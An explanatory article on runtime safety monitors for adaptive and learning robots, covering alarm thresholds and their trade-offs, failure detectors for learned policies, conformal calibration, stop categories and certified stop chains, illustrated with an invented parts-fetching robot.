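# Stopping an adaptive robot or keeping it working: how safety monitors respond to unexpected behaviour

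## Adaptive robots and the monitors that watch them

A safety monitor is a component that observes a robot at work and triggers a response when a set condition holds. It is separate from the program that controls the robot. The monitor may stop the robot, or it may let the work continue under a limit, such as a lower speed, a corrected command or a backup controller. The choice is hardest with adaptive robots, whose behaviour changes after they leave the factory through learning, self-adjustment or updates. When such a robot moves in a way nobody has seen before, the cause may be a fault or an adjustment that keeps the robot useful. Stopping the robot could therefore discard a useful adjustment, while letting it continue could injure someone.

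The fetching robot, an invented example, has a wheeled base and one arm, and it brings metal parts from a store to people at workbenches. Two fingers with rubber pads hold each part by friction. To lift a part of weight *W*, each finger must press with a force of at least *W*/(2*μ*), where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between pad and metal. A one-kilogram part needs about 6 newtons per finger with new pads (*μ* = 0.8) and about 12 with worn pads (*μ* = 0.4). The control program tracks the wear and increases the grip force to compensate. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at 10 newtons and the reading reaches 12. The cause could be worn pads, a faulty force sensor, or fingers that have closed on somebody's hand.

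The robot is hypothetical, but its mechanics are ordinary. A gripper has to adjust its grip strength to friction, according to *Friction-Scaled Vibrotactile Feedback for Real-Time Slip Detection in Manipulation* (2025), and a controller that waits for a slip before it tightens may not apply enough force in time to keep hold of the object. People tighten their grip before an object slips. A good gripper should do the same, and a monitor that measures only force will then record a rise with no visible cause.

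### Three kinds of adaptation

Robots need to adapt because their designers' assumptions stop holding when sensors give conflicting data, parts fail, missions change or people step in. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) sorts these triggers into six categories: knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard software loop for responding to them. The program collects sensor data, works out the current state and likely problems, plans a change and carries it out, using a store of past experience throughout. A newer version checks that the plan is safe before the robot acts on it. The loop has its own "monitor" step, which supports adaptation, whereas a safety monitor sits outside the loop and can overrule its output.

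The smallest adaptations adjust parameters, the numbers inside a program, during work and leave the program's structure unchanged. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), a small four-legged robot pushed a basket towards a goal. When the basket's mass changed, the robot re-estimated it from how the basket moved and pushed harder. In a second test, the robot pushed a box from smooth concrete onto a turf mat. With a comparison controller that used one average friction value, the box stalled on the turf. The fetching robot's grip adjustment is also this kind of adaptation. A close real parallel is the humanoid in *Ctrl-F* (2026), which runs on a learned policy (a trained program, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into movements). When a box held between its palms became heavier, the policy commanded about 18 newtons more force per added kilogram, and 85–90% of the increase went into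 pressing inwards. The policy responded to the box starting to drift out of position, without any reading of mass or force.

A robot can also switch to another configuration after a fault. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, gave a four-legged robot several control programs, each trained for a different failure. A diagnostic network identifies which legs have failed from recent body-sensor readings and activates the matching program. The robot trots when all four legs work, shifts its weight onto the other three when one fails, and drags its body along the ground when both hind legs fail. An observer who saw the dragging would be right to conclude that the robot was broken, but its designers intended it to move that way after such a failure.

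The line between adjusting and switching is blurry. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes a single policy that kept a 68 kg four-legged robot walking after a motor lost power. The policy infers the fault from recent movement and changes the timing of the steps. Switching seems to be uncommon outside research, since *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (2026) describes run-time techniques that go beyond changing parameters as still rare in practice.

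The largest changes come when a robot learns new behaviour from data. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) began with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Sixteen two-armed robots used it for eight tasks, including restocking groceries. The system pooled data from the robots' attempts and from human corrections, trained the policy on it, and sent the improved version back to the robots. The average success rate reached 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this kind of shared update to training fleets of up to 96 robots, so one update can change the behaviour of the whole fleet.

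*VLRLA* (2026) can improve a VLA's behaviour without changing any stored parameters, by adding a module that feeds past attempts and their rewards into later decisions. Comparing the robot's parameters with the approved version would therefore show no difference.

### Why a check before delivery falls short

Safety assessment has traditionally taken place once, before the customer switches the machine on. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) wrote that this approach assumes the system is available in its final form and that assessors can predict every condition it will meet. The technical specification for robots that work beside people, then in draft, called for the hardware, software, workplace and task all to be in their final form.

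Parameter adjustment mostly breaks the assumption about conditions. An assessor who tests the fetching robot only with new pads never sees it grip with 12 newtons of force. The assessor can narrow this gap fairly easily by also testing worn pads and limiting the grip force.

Switching between configurations is harder to cover. Engineers can specify in advance each configuration and when it applies, and Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023) recommends this approach partly because it leaves the risk analysis with human safety managers. But one switch leads to others. In Fraunhofer's example, a car enters a cold valley and the sensor that measures its turning rate loses calibration. The system substitutes a less accurate estimate, and every component that depends on it has to adjust. The system can also misdiagnose the problem and switch to a configuration that is sound in itself but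 wrong for the robot's actual condition.

Safety testing assumes that a robot is in its final form, but learning breaks this assumption because the policy that passed the test is no longer the one in control. Learning from a safe demonstration also does not guarantee safe behaviour. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration, but ended with a very different hand motion because its hand and grip differed from the human's. An assessment of the demonstration would not have applied to the robot's motion.

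They proposed moving part of the assessment to the time of operation, when a monitor has to check only the behaviour the robot actually adopts instead of the enormous number it might have adopted. More than ten years later, Sartaj and colleagues still counted verifying adaptive behaviour under uncertainty among the field's open problems. The monitor itself may be the part that learns. According to the European Parliament's summary, the machinery categories in Annex I of the EU's Machinery Regulation include safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

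### The parts of a monitor

A monitor has a signal, a threshold, a response and a reset. The signal is a quantity the monitor computes as the robot works. It can be as simple as grip force or the age of the last camera image, or it can be a score from another neural network. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses a signal *s* that measures how much the current run has departed from successful runs. The threshold is a number *δ*, and the detection time is the first moment when *s* exceeds *δ*. If that never happens, the detection time is infinite and the monitor raises no alarm.

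The reset is the rule for ending the response, and it deserves as much care as the alarm. Some monitors let the robot resume as soon as the trigger disappears, while others set further conditions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe ThriftyDAgger, which calls in a human supervisor when the estimated risk of failing the task is high. It returns control to the robot only when the robot's proposed action agrees with the supervisor's and the risk has dropped below a second threshold. With a single threshold, control could pass back and forth every few seconds if the estimated risk hovered around it.

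Responses range from a note in a file to the loss of all power:

| Response | What happens | On the invented fetching robot |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The monitor records the event and the work continues | The 12-newton reading goes into a maintenance file |
| Warn | A person receives an alert | A lamp on the base turns amber |
| Slow | The robot continues under a speed limit | The base drives at half speed |
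| Correct | The monitor changes a command before it reaches the motors | Grip force stays at 10 newtons, and a one-kilogram part slips from worn pads |
| Hand over | A person or a fallback controller (a simpler program that drives the robot towards a safe state) takes over | The fallback controller sets the part down on the nearest surface |
| Stop | Movement ends, with or without power to the motors | The base and arm halt, with the fingers still closed |
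| Cut power | The motors lose power at once | The fingers may go slack and drop the part |

The responses are ordered by how much they interfere with the robot's work, but a more disruptive response is not always safer. Gao and colleagues point out that cutting power can release a load and that freezing a legged robot mid-stride may make it fall. Machinery standards therefore classify stops by what happens to the power.

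How quickly a monitor must respond depends on the failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic movement, which a monitor should catch quickly, from smooth movement that makes no progress, which does not call for immediate intervention.

*Enhancing robot autonomy*, by Rizwan, describes a small trial in which a medicine-delivery robot met four hazards. It slowed down at one and retracted and switched controllers at another, completing the task both times. At the other two, the monitor stopped the robot and backed it away. Whether the task then succeeded depended on what the robot could do next. In one case, the planning software found a longer route and the robot completed the delivery. In the other, the software found no alternative and the task failed.

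### Four outcomes and one threshold

Crossing the monitor's verdict with the true situation gives four outcomes:

- Hazard caught: the fingers have closed on a hand, and the alarm sounds in time.
- Hazard missed: the fingers have closed on a hand, and the alarm stays silent or comes too late.
- False alarm: the alarm sounds although the robot would have carried on safely and successfully, for instance with worn pads and a firm grip.
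- Correct silence: nothing is wrong and the work continues.

False alarms are hard to count because the response changes what happens next. If the robot stops and nobody gets hurt, the stop may have prevented an injury or there may have been no danger. Gao and colleagues insist on independent evidence of the failure or its early signs, since an alarm is not false just because the intervention worked. A correct alarm can also be useless if the response it triggers does not help. *RESCUE* (2026) studies this problem by replaying episodes with and without the intervention.

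Missed hazards cost safety. False alarms cost availability, the share of time in which the robot is able to do its job. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, turn these costs into three measures, each an average over the situations the robot may meet:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the score of a robot that never misperceives anything minus the score with the monitor.
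- Availability cost is the progress on the task without the monitor minus the progress with it.

The first two always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored robot, so any danger the monitor fails to remove counts as residual hazard. Availability cost is not part of that sum. A monitor that never let the fetching robot move would leave almost no residual hazard, but the robot would make no deliveries. The scores also apply only to the model and setting tested, which matters a good deal when the robot keeps learning.

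To illustrate the threshold's effect, suppose the fetching robot makes 1,000 trips and a real hazard arises on ten of them. With the alarm set at 10 newtons, the monitor catches nine hazards and raises 60 false alarms. At 15 newtons, it catches six and raises five. If each false alarm stops the robot for two minutes, the lower setting loses two hours of work and the higher one loses ten minutes. The lower setting therefore saves three more people from a crushed hand but loses an extra hour and fifty minutes of work, and most people would accept that trade-off. They might hesitate to lower the threshold again if doing so could catch the tenth hazard but stop the robot on every second trip.

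Safety and availability conflict here because worn pads and trapped hands produce forces in overlapping ranges. Lowering the alarm threshold detects more trapped hands but also causes more false alarms from worn pads. No threshold can prevent both missed detections and false alarms while the ranges overlap.

A better signal can reduce the overlap. The fetching robot's monitor could compare the force with an estimate of pad wear, so that it allows 12 newtons on old pads but not on new ones. The rule can also change with the situation. Fraunhofer describes a small passenger vehicle that stops whenever pedestrians come too close. That rule is sensible while the vehicle is moving but would leave it stranded in a crowd, so from a standstill it instead creeps into gaps while checking that people are paying attention and moving aside.

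A milder response shortens the interruption from each false alarm without reducing the number of alarms. If the fetching robot slowed down for five seconds instead of stopping for two minutes, the 60 false alarms would slow it for five minutes in total. But slowing the base does not protect a hand that is already between the robot's fingers.

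## How a monitor tells unsafe behaviour from merely unexpected behaviour

Many monitors measure novelty because it is easier to measure than danger. But a robot may handle an unfamiliar scene without trouble, and it may fail in a familiar one because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small control errors add up. *EqC* (2026) lists these causes and concludes that a person should take over only when the robot is failing its task, however unfamiliar the scene looks. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs, since data unlike the training data can be harmless and similar data can be dangerous.

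Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, measured the difference between unfamiliarity and failure with two simulated mobile robots whose task was to close a box together. With boxes like those in training, the learned policy succeeded in 91% of runs, and three detectors that scored how unfamiliar the scene looked raised no alarm in 95–98% of those successful runs. When the researchers changed the size and proportions of the boxes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but all three detectors raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones.

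Failing a task is also different from being dangerous. The fetching robot fails harmlessly if it leaves a part on the wrong workbench, but it can brush past someone at full speed and still succeed by delivering on time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that task-completion rates lump safe successes together with those reached through unsafe behaviour. Researchers score most of the detectors below on whether the task succeeded, so an alarm means that the run will probably fail and is weaker evidence that somebody may get hurt.

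### A limp that works

A monitor that stops a robot whenever it behaves in a new way could prevent it from recovering from damage. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully et al., 2014) describes how a walking robot can find a new gait by trial and error. Before the robot goes to work, a computer builds a map that predicts the performance of thousands of behaviours. After the robot is damaged, it uses the map to choose which behaviours to try, and it finds one that works in less than two minutes without diagnosing the fault. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) extends the idea so that a robot can recover while continuing its task among obstacles. The robots in that study regained most of their walking ability without human help.

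A monitor that compares every step with the normal gait would usefully raise an alarm when a leg breaks. But it would raise more alarms while the robot tried other gaits, and would keep raising them after the robot had found a limp that works. The robot would never find that limp if the first alarm stopped it for good. A list of approved gaits would not help much either, because the adaptation method picks from thousands of candidates and nobody knows in advance which one it will choose.

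Some of the alarms during the trials could be justified. *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (2016) points out that a robot using Cully's method may perform poorly in its first attempts after the damage. A robot lurching beside a staircase and one limping steadily across an empty floor both differ from the normal gait, but only the first is a hazard. To tell them apart, the monitor needs signals about consequences, such as body tilt, forward speed and the distance to the nearest edge or person.

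### Distance from familiar data

A monitor can also use several other signals from a learned policy. The first is the policy's features, the long lists of numbers that its neural network computes from each camera image before it outputs a movement. The monitor can store the features from the training data and measure how far the current ones are from those.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation by the normal spread. For one feature *x* with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the squared distance is ((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)². If the mean is 5, a reading of 15 gives a squared distance of 100 when *σ* is 1 but only 1 when *σ* is 10. For a list of features *f*, the formula becomes (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*), where the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together.

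*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) used this distance as half of a detector and tested it with two VLAs on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs per task. The distance often rose before the robot moved erratically, and it was good for detecting when a robot kept retrying the same failed action. But it can miss failures in which the features stay close to the training data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reported less encouraging results for five novelty detectors on a simulated benchmark with a current VLA. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was between 0.54 and 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5.

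The detector in *SAFE* (2025) uses the same kind of features but also learns from failures. *SAFE* reports that when a VLA fails, its features tend to fall in one region, even when the tasks differ. The detector is a small network trained on successful and failed runs to output a failure score. On simulated tasks that it had not seen, it reached an average AUC of 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The detector was also tested on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successes and 30 failures for each. Collecting those 390 failures would be hard to justify for a robot that works near people. A new kind of failure may also fall outside the region the detector has learned.

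### Disagreement and scatter in the plans

Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. If each plan covers eight steps and the robot carries out two before replanning, the last six steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first six of the new one. If the old plan passed a box on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may be about to hit the box.

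Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues built, uses this overlap for one of its two tests. A policy may have several good options at any moment, so comparing one old plan with one new plan could mislead. Sentinel samples many plans each time, measures the statistical difference between the old and new sets, and adds up these differences over the run. It raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

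VLA-FAIL has a version that needs less computation and compares each plan with the next. It divides the average difference in hand position by the robot's speed, because a one-centimetre mismatch matters more in slow, precise work, and smooths the result over time. The detector raises an alarm if either this score or the feature distance crosses its threshold. Both tests together add one to three milliseconds to each planning step. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested an even simpler signal in simulation, counting how often a robot's commands reversed direction, and obtained AUCs of 0.79 to 0.93 for three types of policy.

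A monitor can also sample many plans at one moment and measure how widely they scatter. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this with a detector called FIPER. It uses entropy rather than variance because variance is large when half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though both routes are fine. To calculate entropy, FIPER sorts the planned positions into bins and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of plans in each bin. Plans split equally between two bins give 0.69, while plans spread evenly over eight bins give 2.08.

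FIPER combines this score with a novelty test. One small network has fixed random settings, and a second learns to copy its output on successful runs. When the robot meets something unfamiliar, the second network copies less accurately, and the size of its error is the novelty score. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores have been high over a short window. In five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair with real robots, it caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs. When either score could trigger the alarm, the same type of threshold caught every failure but raised no alarm in only 5% of successful runs. Evidently, the policy's plans did not also scatter in most of the unfamiliar scenes it could handle.

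Other evidence supports looking beyond novelty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested an uncertainty score computed from several copies of a policy. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two novelty detectors. Sampling several plans takes time, however. *SAFE* found that drawing ten plans instead of one made two VLAs about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

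A monitor that checks for disagreement or scatter won't catch a policy that consistently does the wrong thing. If the fetching robot always plans a smooth route to the wrong workbench, its plans will agree with one another. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that stops or ignores its instruction.

### Lack of progress and wrong predictions

Sentinel's second test covers some of these smooth failures. It uses a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, to judge whether the robot is still on course to finish. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. When it received only a single image instead of the video in the box-closing task, it flagged every run as a failure.

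In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed smoothly, the plan-disagreement test caught 44% of failures. Adding the video test raised this to 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. On a real mobile robot pushing a chair, the plan-disagreement test caught eight of ten failures, the video test caught nine, and together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successes. Twenty runs are too few to say much about rare failures. The model used for the video test took an average of 14 seconds to answer, and the test missed 23% of failures in the box-closing task, where erratic movement was the main problem. The video test is therefore much better suited to detecting a stalled robot than one about to hit something.

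A world model is a learned program that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. In the simplest use, the monitor compares this prediction with what the robot then observes. If the fetching robot lifts its arm and the world model predicts a part between the fingers, an empty gripper produces a large prediction error. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a checker of this kind whose world model is separate from the policy and stays fixed during the check, so a fault in the policy does not directly alter the world model.

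Monitors can use world models in other ways:

- *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) trains the model only on normal runs of a real two-armed robot and treats the model's own uncertainty as the alarm signal.
- *Foresight* (2026) feeds the model's predictions to a detector that learns from whether each whole run succeeded or failed.
- Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, predict the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out, which leaves time to block it.

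A monitor that detects only surprises will miss a mistake that unfolds as predicted, such as a careful delivery to the wrong bench. It may also flag a harmless change that is new to the world model, such as a part sliding a little on worn pads before the grip tightens. *Foresight* adds that computing demands and delay make large world models hard to run on the robot itself, especially for tasks that need quick reactions.

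### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Each of these signals needs a threshold, and designers often lack enough recorded failures to choose one by trial. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from successful runs instead. The designer records the highest score in each successful run and chooses *α*, the acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm. With *n* runs, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of these scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

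Suppose the fetching robot makes nine successful deliveries with these highest scores, in ascending order:

2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 6.8

If the workshop accepts false alarms in 20% of successful runs, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the threshold is 4.2. If the next successful run resembles these nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking from lowest to highest. It exceeds 4.2 only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a 2 in 10 chance.

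A 10% limit raises the threshold to 6.8, so one odd delivery determines how sensitive the monitor is. A 5% limit would require the tenth-lowest of nine scores, which does not exist, so the workshop would need at least 19 runs. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 calibration runs and a 5% limit, where the rule also picks the highest score, and they warn that a single outlier can raise the threshold a great deal. On a task with blocks, the feature distance caught only 3% of one VLA's failures at its calibrated threshold, while plan disagreement caught 82%. Across five of the six tasks, the full detector caught from 33% to 100% of failures.

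The calculation assumes that new runs and calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning they could have come in any order without changing the odds. That assumption is doubtful for an adaptive robot. Nine deliveries with new pads are weak evidence about deliveries with worn pads, and retraining the policy can make all nine out of date. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* acknowledges violating the assumption but reports that the calibration still worked in its tests.

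Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits false alarms only in familiar, successful runs. It does not cover unfamiliar successes, where the box-closing detectors went wrong, or missed failures, since the calculation uses no failure data. FIPER's 91% detection rate came from a threshold that varies during the run and has no guarantee. With a type of threshold that has one, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successful runs. The resulting 16% false-alarm rate was above the chosen limit of 1% to 10%, but the tests included altered objects and positions, which the guarantee does not cover.

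### When a good score makes a poor alarm

A detector can separate failures from successes very well and still be unusable. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a simple detector on a VLA's features while a black rectangle hid part of the camera image. Within failed runs, it separated the steps just before failure from other steps with an AUC of 0.972. But it also averaged 3.32 warnings per run when the image was clear. Some of those warnings may have been right, because the policy failed 43 of 100 clear-image runs in the main test. The threshold was also a poor fit, because it was set so that 5% of individual steps would exceed it. A run has many steps, so several warnings per run are unsurprising. Conformal calibration avoids this by using the highest score from each run.

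Elapsed time can also inflate a score. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, while successful ones end when the task is done. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a result from *RESCUE* in which a monitor that only counted the robot's plans reached a perfect AUC of 1.000. A progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when a control limited it to the early part of the runs. Römer and colleagues found a similar effect in scores that add up over a run, as Sentinel's disagreement score does. These scores separate failed runs from successful ones largely because failed runs last longer. A long delay is a good reason to check on a robot, but it gives no early warning of a collision.

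Recorded failures can also make detection look easier if they include many frames from after things started to go wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) found that such frames made up 64–66% of one VLA's simulated failures. On a real robot, where an operator stepped in early, they made up only 9–14%, or about two seconds. The detector for the real robot scored 0.84, but with so few attempts the plausible range was 0.64 to 1.00. These scores don't measure whether acting on the alarm would have improved the outcome.

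### Physical limits

A rule-based monitor checks a physical quantity, regardless of what caused the robot's behaviour. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. If the fetching robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres to stop. The monitor must act before an obstacle comes closer than that. The limit is the same whether the policy has misread the scene, learned a new route or received a bad update. Engineers can check the calculation by hand, and it needs no examples of past failures.

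The weakness of physical limits is that they include no information about the task. Gupta tested speed limits on three policies in 450 simulated runs and found that violations barely predicted task failure, with AUCs of 0.41 to 0.69. One policy for a two-armed robot failed 38% of the time, mostly by making wrong movements that looked physically valid. Gupta calls this a blind spot in the most common safety check for VLAs. That criticism is fair if engineers use speed to predict failure, but speed limits are meant to reduce how hard a robot can hit someone, and they do so even when violations don't predict whether the task will succeed.

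Simple rules can also be too cautious. Ferreira and colleagues describe a car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for another moving vehicle. A laser cannot reliably distinguish the two, so a rule based on laser data would have to stop the car for both. A camera could distinguish them, but only with the kind of learned perception that the monitor is supposed to check. The fetching robot's 10-newton limit is too cautious in the same way once its pads are worn. For hazards that can injure someone quickly, the physical limit is still the better basis for a monitor, and learned detectors can then look for failures that stay within it. Seligmann and colleagues say that safety around people cannot depend on VLA-FAIL's predictions alone.

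### What a monitored condition should specify

An alarm protects nobody if it comes too late or reaches someone who cannot act on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes this point about human operators, who may lack the information, time or authority to intervene. Each condition that a monitor checks should therefore come with five entries, shown here for the fetching robot's grip:

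- Assumption: parts weigh at most one kilogram, and the friction coefficient of the pads stays at 0.4 or above.
- Signal: the measured grip force minus the force that the current pad wear requires.
- Threshold: 3 newtons, set from successful deliveries with both new and worn pads.
- Response and deadline: the fingers stop tightening within a tenth of a second.
- Who decides: the monitor stops the tightening without asking anyone, and a technician decides when the robot may resume.

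The entries constrain one another. A deadline of 0.1 seconds rules out a video model that takes 14 seconds to produce a result, however accurate it is. If the workshop starts sending two-kilogram parts, the assumption no longer holds, and someone has to review the threshold even if the monitor has never raised an alarm.

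## How a stop works and what it guarantees

When a monitor's alarm calls for a safety-rated stop, a chain of hardware separate from the robot's control program usually carries it out. Suppose a fixed robot arm fills the shelves in the store where the fetching robot collects its parts. A fence surrounds the arm except on one side, where a light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts, covers the opening. A person walks through the curtain while the arm is moving.

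Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, divide what happens next into three stages:

1. Detection: the person's body blocks a beam, and the curtain's output signal switches off.
2. Evaluation: a safety controller, an industrial computer that constantly checks itself for faults, reads the missing signal and orders a stop.
3. Reaction: two contactors, which are heavy switches in the motors' power supply, spring open. The motors lose power and brakes hold the arm still.

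A current keeps the contactors closed, so a broken wire also stops the arm. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a test cell around a humanoid robot. Its curtain took 11 milliseconds, the controller's input module up to 10 and the controller itself up to 40. The first two stages, detection and evaluation, therefore take up to about 0.06 seconds in total. Bringing a heavy machine to rest takes most of the remaining time.

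### Stop categories and kinds of stop

The electrical standard EN 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

| Category | Power to the motors | On the shelf-filling arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ends at once | The brakes clamp, and the arm may leave its planned path as it halts |
| 1 | Continues until the machine is still, then ends | The motors slow the arm along its path, and then the contactors open |
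| 2 | Continues during and after the stop | The motors hold the arm in position |

Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, but nothing steers the arm as it slows. Category 1 keeps the arm under control as long as the motors and their electronics still work. Category 2 allows the quickest restart, but a control fault could set the arm moving again.

Stops are also classified by purpose, separately from their category. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218-1:2025, and its British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists three kinds. A protective stop is automatic, like the one the light curtain triggers. An emergency stop needs a person to press a button, and it supplements the automatic safeguards. The third kind, the normal stop, is new in the 2025 edition.

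According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the normal stop is for ordinary occasions such as the end of a shift, and it should halt the robot without accidentally releasing the load. It is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. A worker who uses the emergency stop every evening may halt the arm abruptly while it is holding a part, and colleagues may learn to ignore a button that people press when nothing is wrong. A normal stop is also useful for adaptive robots because people will often see one move oddly and want to pause it for a closer look, without thinking that anyone is in danger.

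### What makes the chain certifiable

Assessors can certify a stop chain because they can estimate how often it would fail to act. Ding and colleagues illustrate the method with a published Siemens example, an emergency stop made up of a button, a safety controller and two contactors.

The contactors sit one after the other in the power supply, so either can stop the machine if the other sticks. A single power surge can weld both shut, so one of the two calculation methods in the example assumes that 10% of faults affect both channels. On that assumption, if each contactor sticks closed once in ten million hours, the pair fails about once in a hundred million hours. The second contactor therefore makes the cut-off about ten times as reliable. The improvement would be far greater if the faults were independent, because both contactors would almost never be stuck at the same time.

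A spare switch is little help if the first one is stuck and nobody knows, so the controller compares the two signals from the button and checks that both contactors respond. The Siemens calculation uses a figure of at least 99% for the share of dangerous faults that these checks find.

The result is the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, or PFHD. A failure counts as dangerous if it would leave the chain unable to stop the machine. The Siemens example gives the following figures under two standards, here converted to failures per billion hours:

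| Stage | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (button) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Evaluation (controller with input and output modules) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Total | 7.4 | 12.4 |

The first total, 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour before rounding, means one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or 15,500 years of continuous operation. A company running 10,000 such chains continuously could expect about two dangerous failures every three years. A failure would lead to injury only if someone needed the stop before the fault was discovered. The two methods differ by a factor of five for the same pair of contactors, so the totals are best read as orders of magnitude. Both totals are well within the highest level in each standard, PL e (performance level e) and SIL 3 (safety integrity level 3), which allow fewer than 100 dangerous failures per billion hours.

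Most robot stops can meet a lower target than PL e. The previous edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for all safety functions, which allows a rate of dangerous failures ten times higher than PL e does. The 2025 edition sets a default level for each function. IBF Solutions reports that the default is PL d for a protective stop and only PL c for an emergency stop. The emergency stop can be less reliable because it is a backup, while people rely on the protective stop every time they cross the light curtain. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the wider revision, which took nearly eight years, as a move from implied to explicit safety requirements.

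The Siemens PFHD figure covers only the response to a button press, so it does not include the chance that nobody presses the button in time. It also excludes needless stops, which reduce availability, and it applies only to the parts in the example. A cell with a light curtain needs its own calculation, which Ding and colleagues have not yet done for theirs.

A certified chain also does not make every trigger trustworthy. The humanoid in Ding and colleagues' cell also stops when an onboard laser scanner detects an obstacle, but they leave this function out of the safety case because nobody has established its performance level, its ability to detect its own faults or its independence from the rest of the robot. Nobody has established these properties for the learned detectors described earlier either. One of them could trigger the two contactors, but if it missed 9% of failures, as FIPER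 did, the contactors' low failure rate of a few per billion hours would make little difference.

### How reaction time becomes floor space

A person who breaks a beam keeps walking while the arm slows down. The curtain must therefore stand far enough away for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

Here *K* is the person's approach speed, which is 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking body and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm. *T* is the total time from the broken beam to standstill. *C* allows for how far a hand can pass between the beams before the curtain detects it, and equals 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the width in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

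Suppose the shelf-filling arm has a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, so *C* is 128 millimetres. Detection and evaluation take 0.06 seconds, and the contactors and brakes need another 0.44, so *T* is 0.5 seconds. For a walking person:

*S* = 1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 millimetres

If the open side is three metres wide, the workshop has to keep about 2.8 square metres of floor empty. Every extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres to the distance and nearly half a square metre to the empty area. Halving the braking time would bring the curtain 35 centimetres closer, compared with 5 centimetres for halving the electronic delay.

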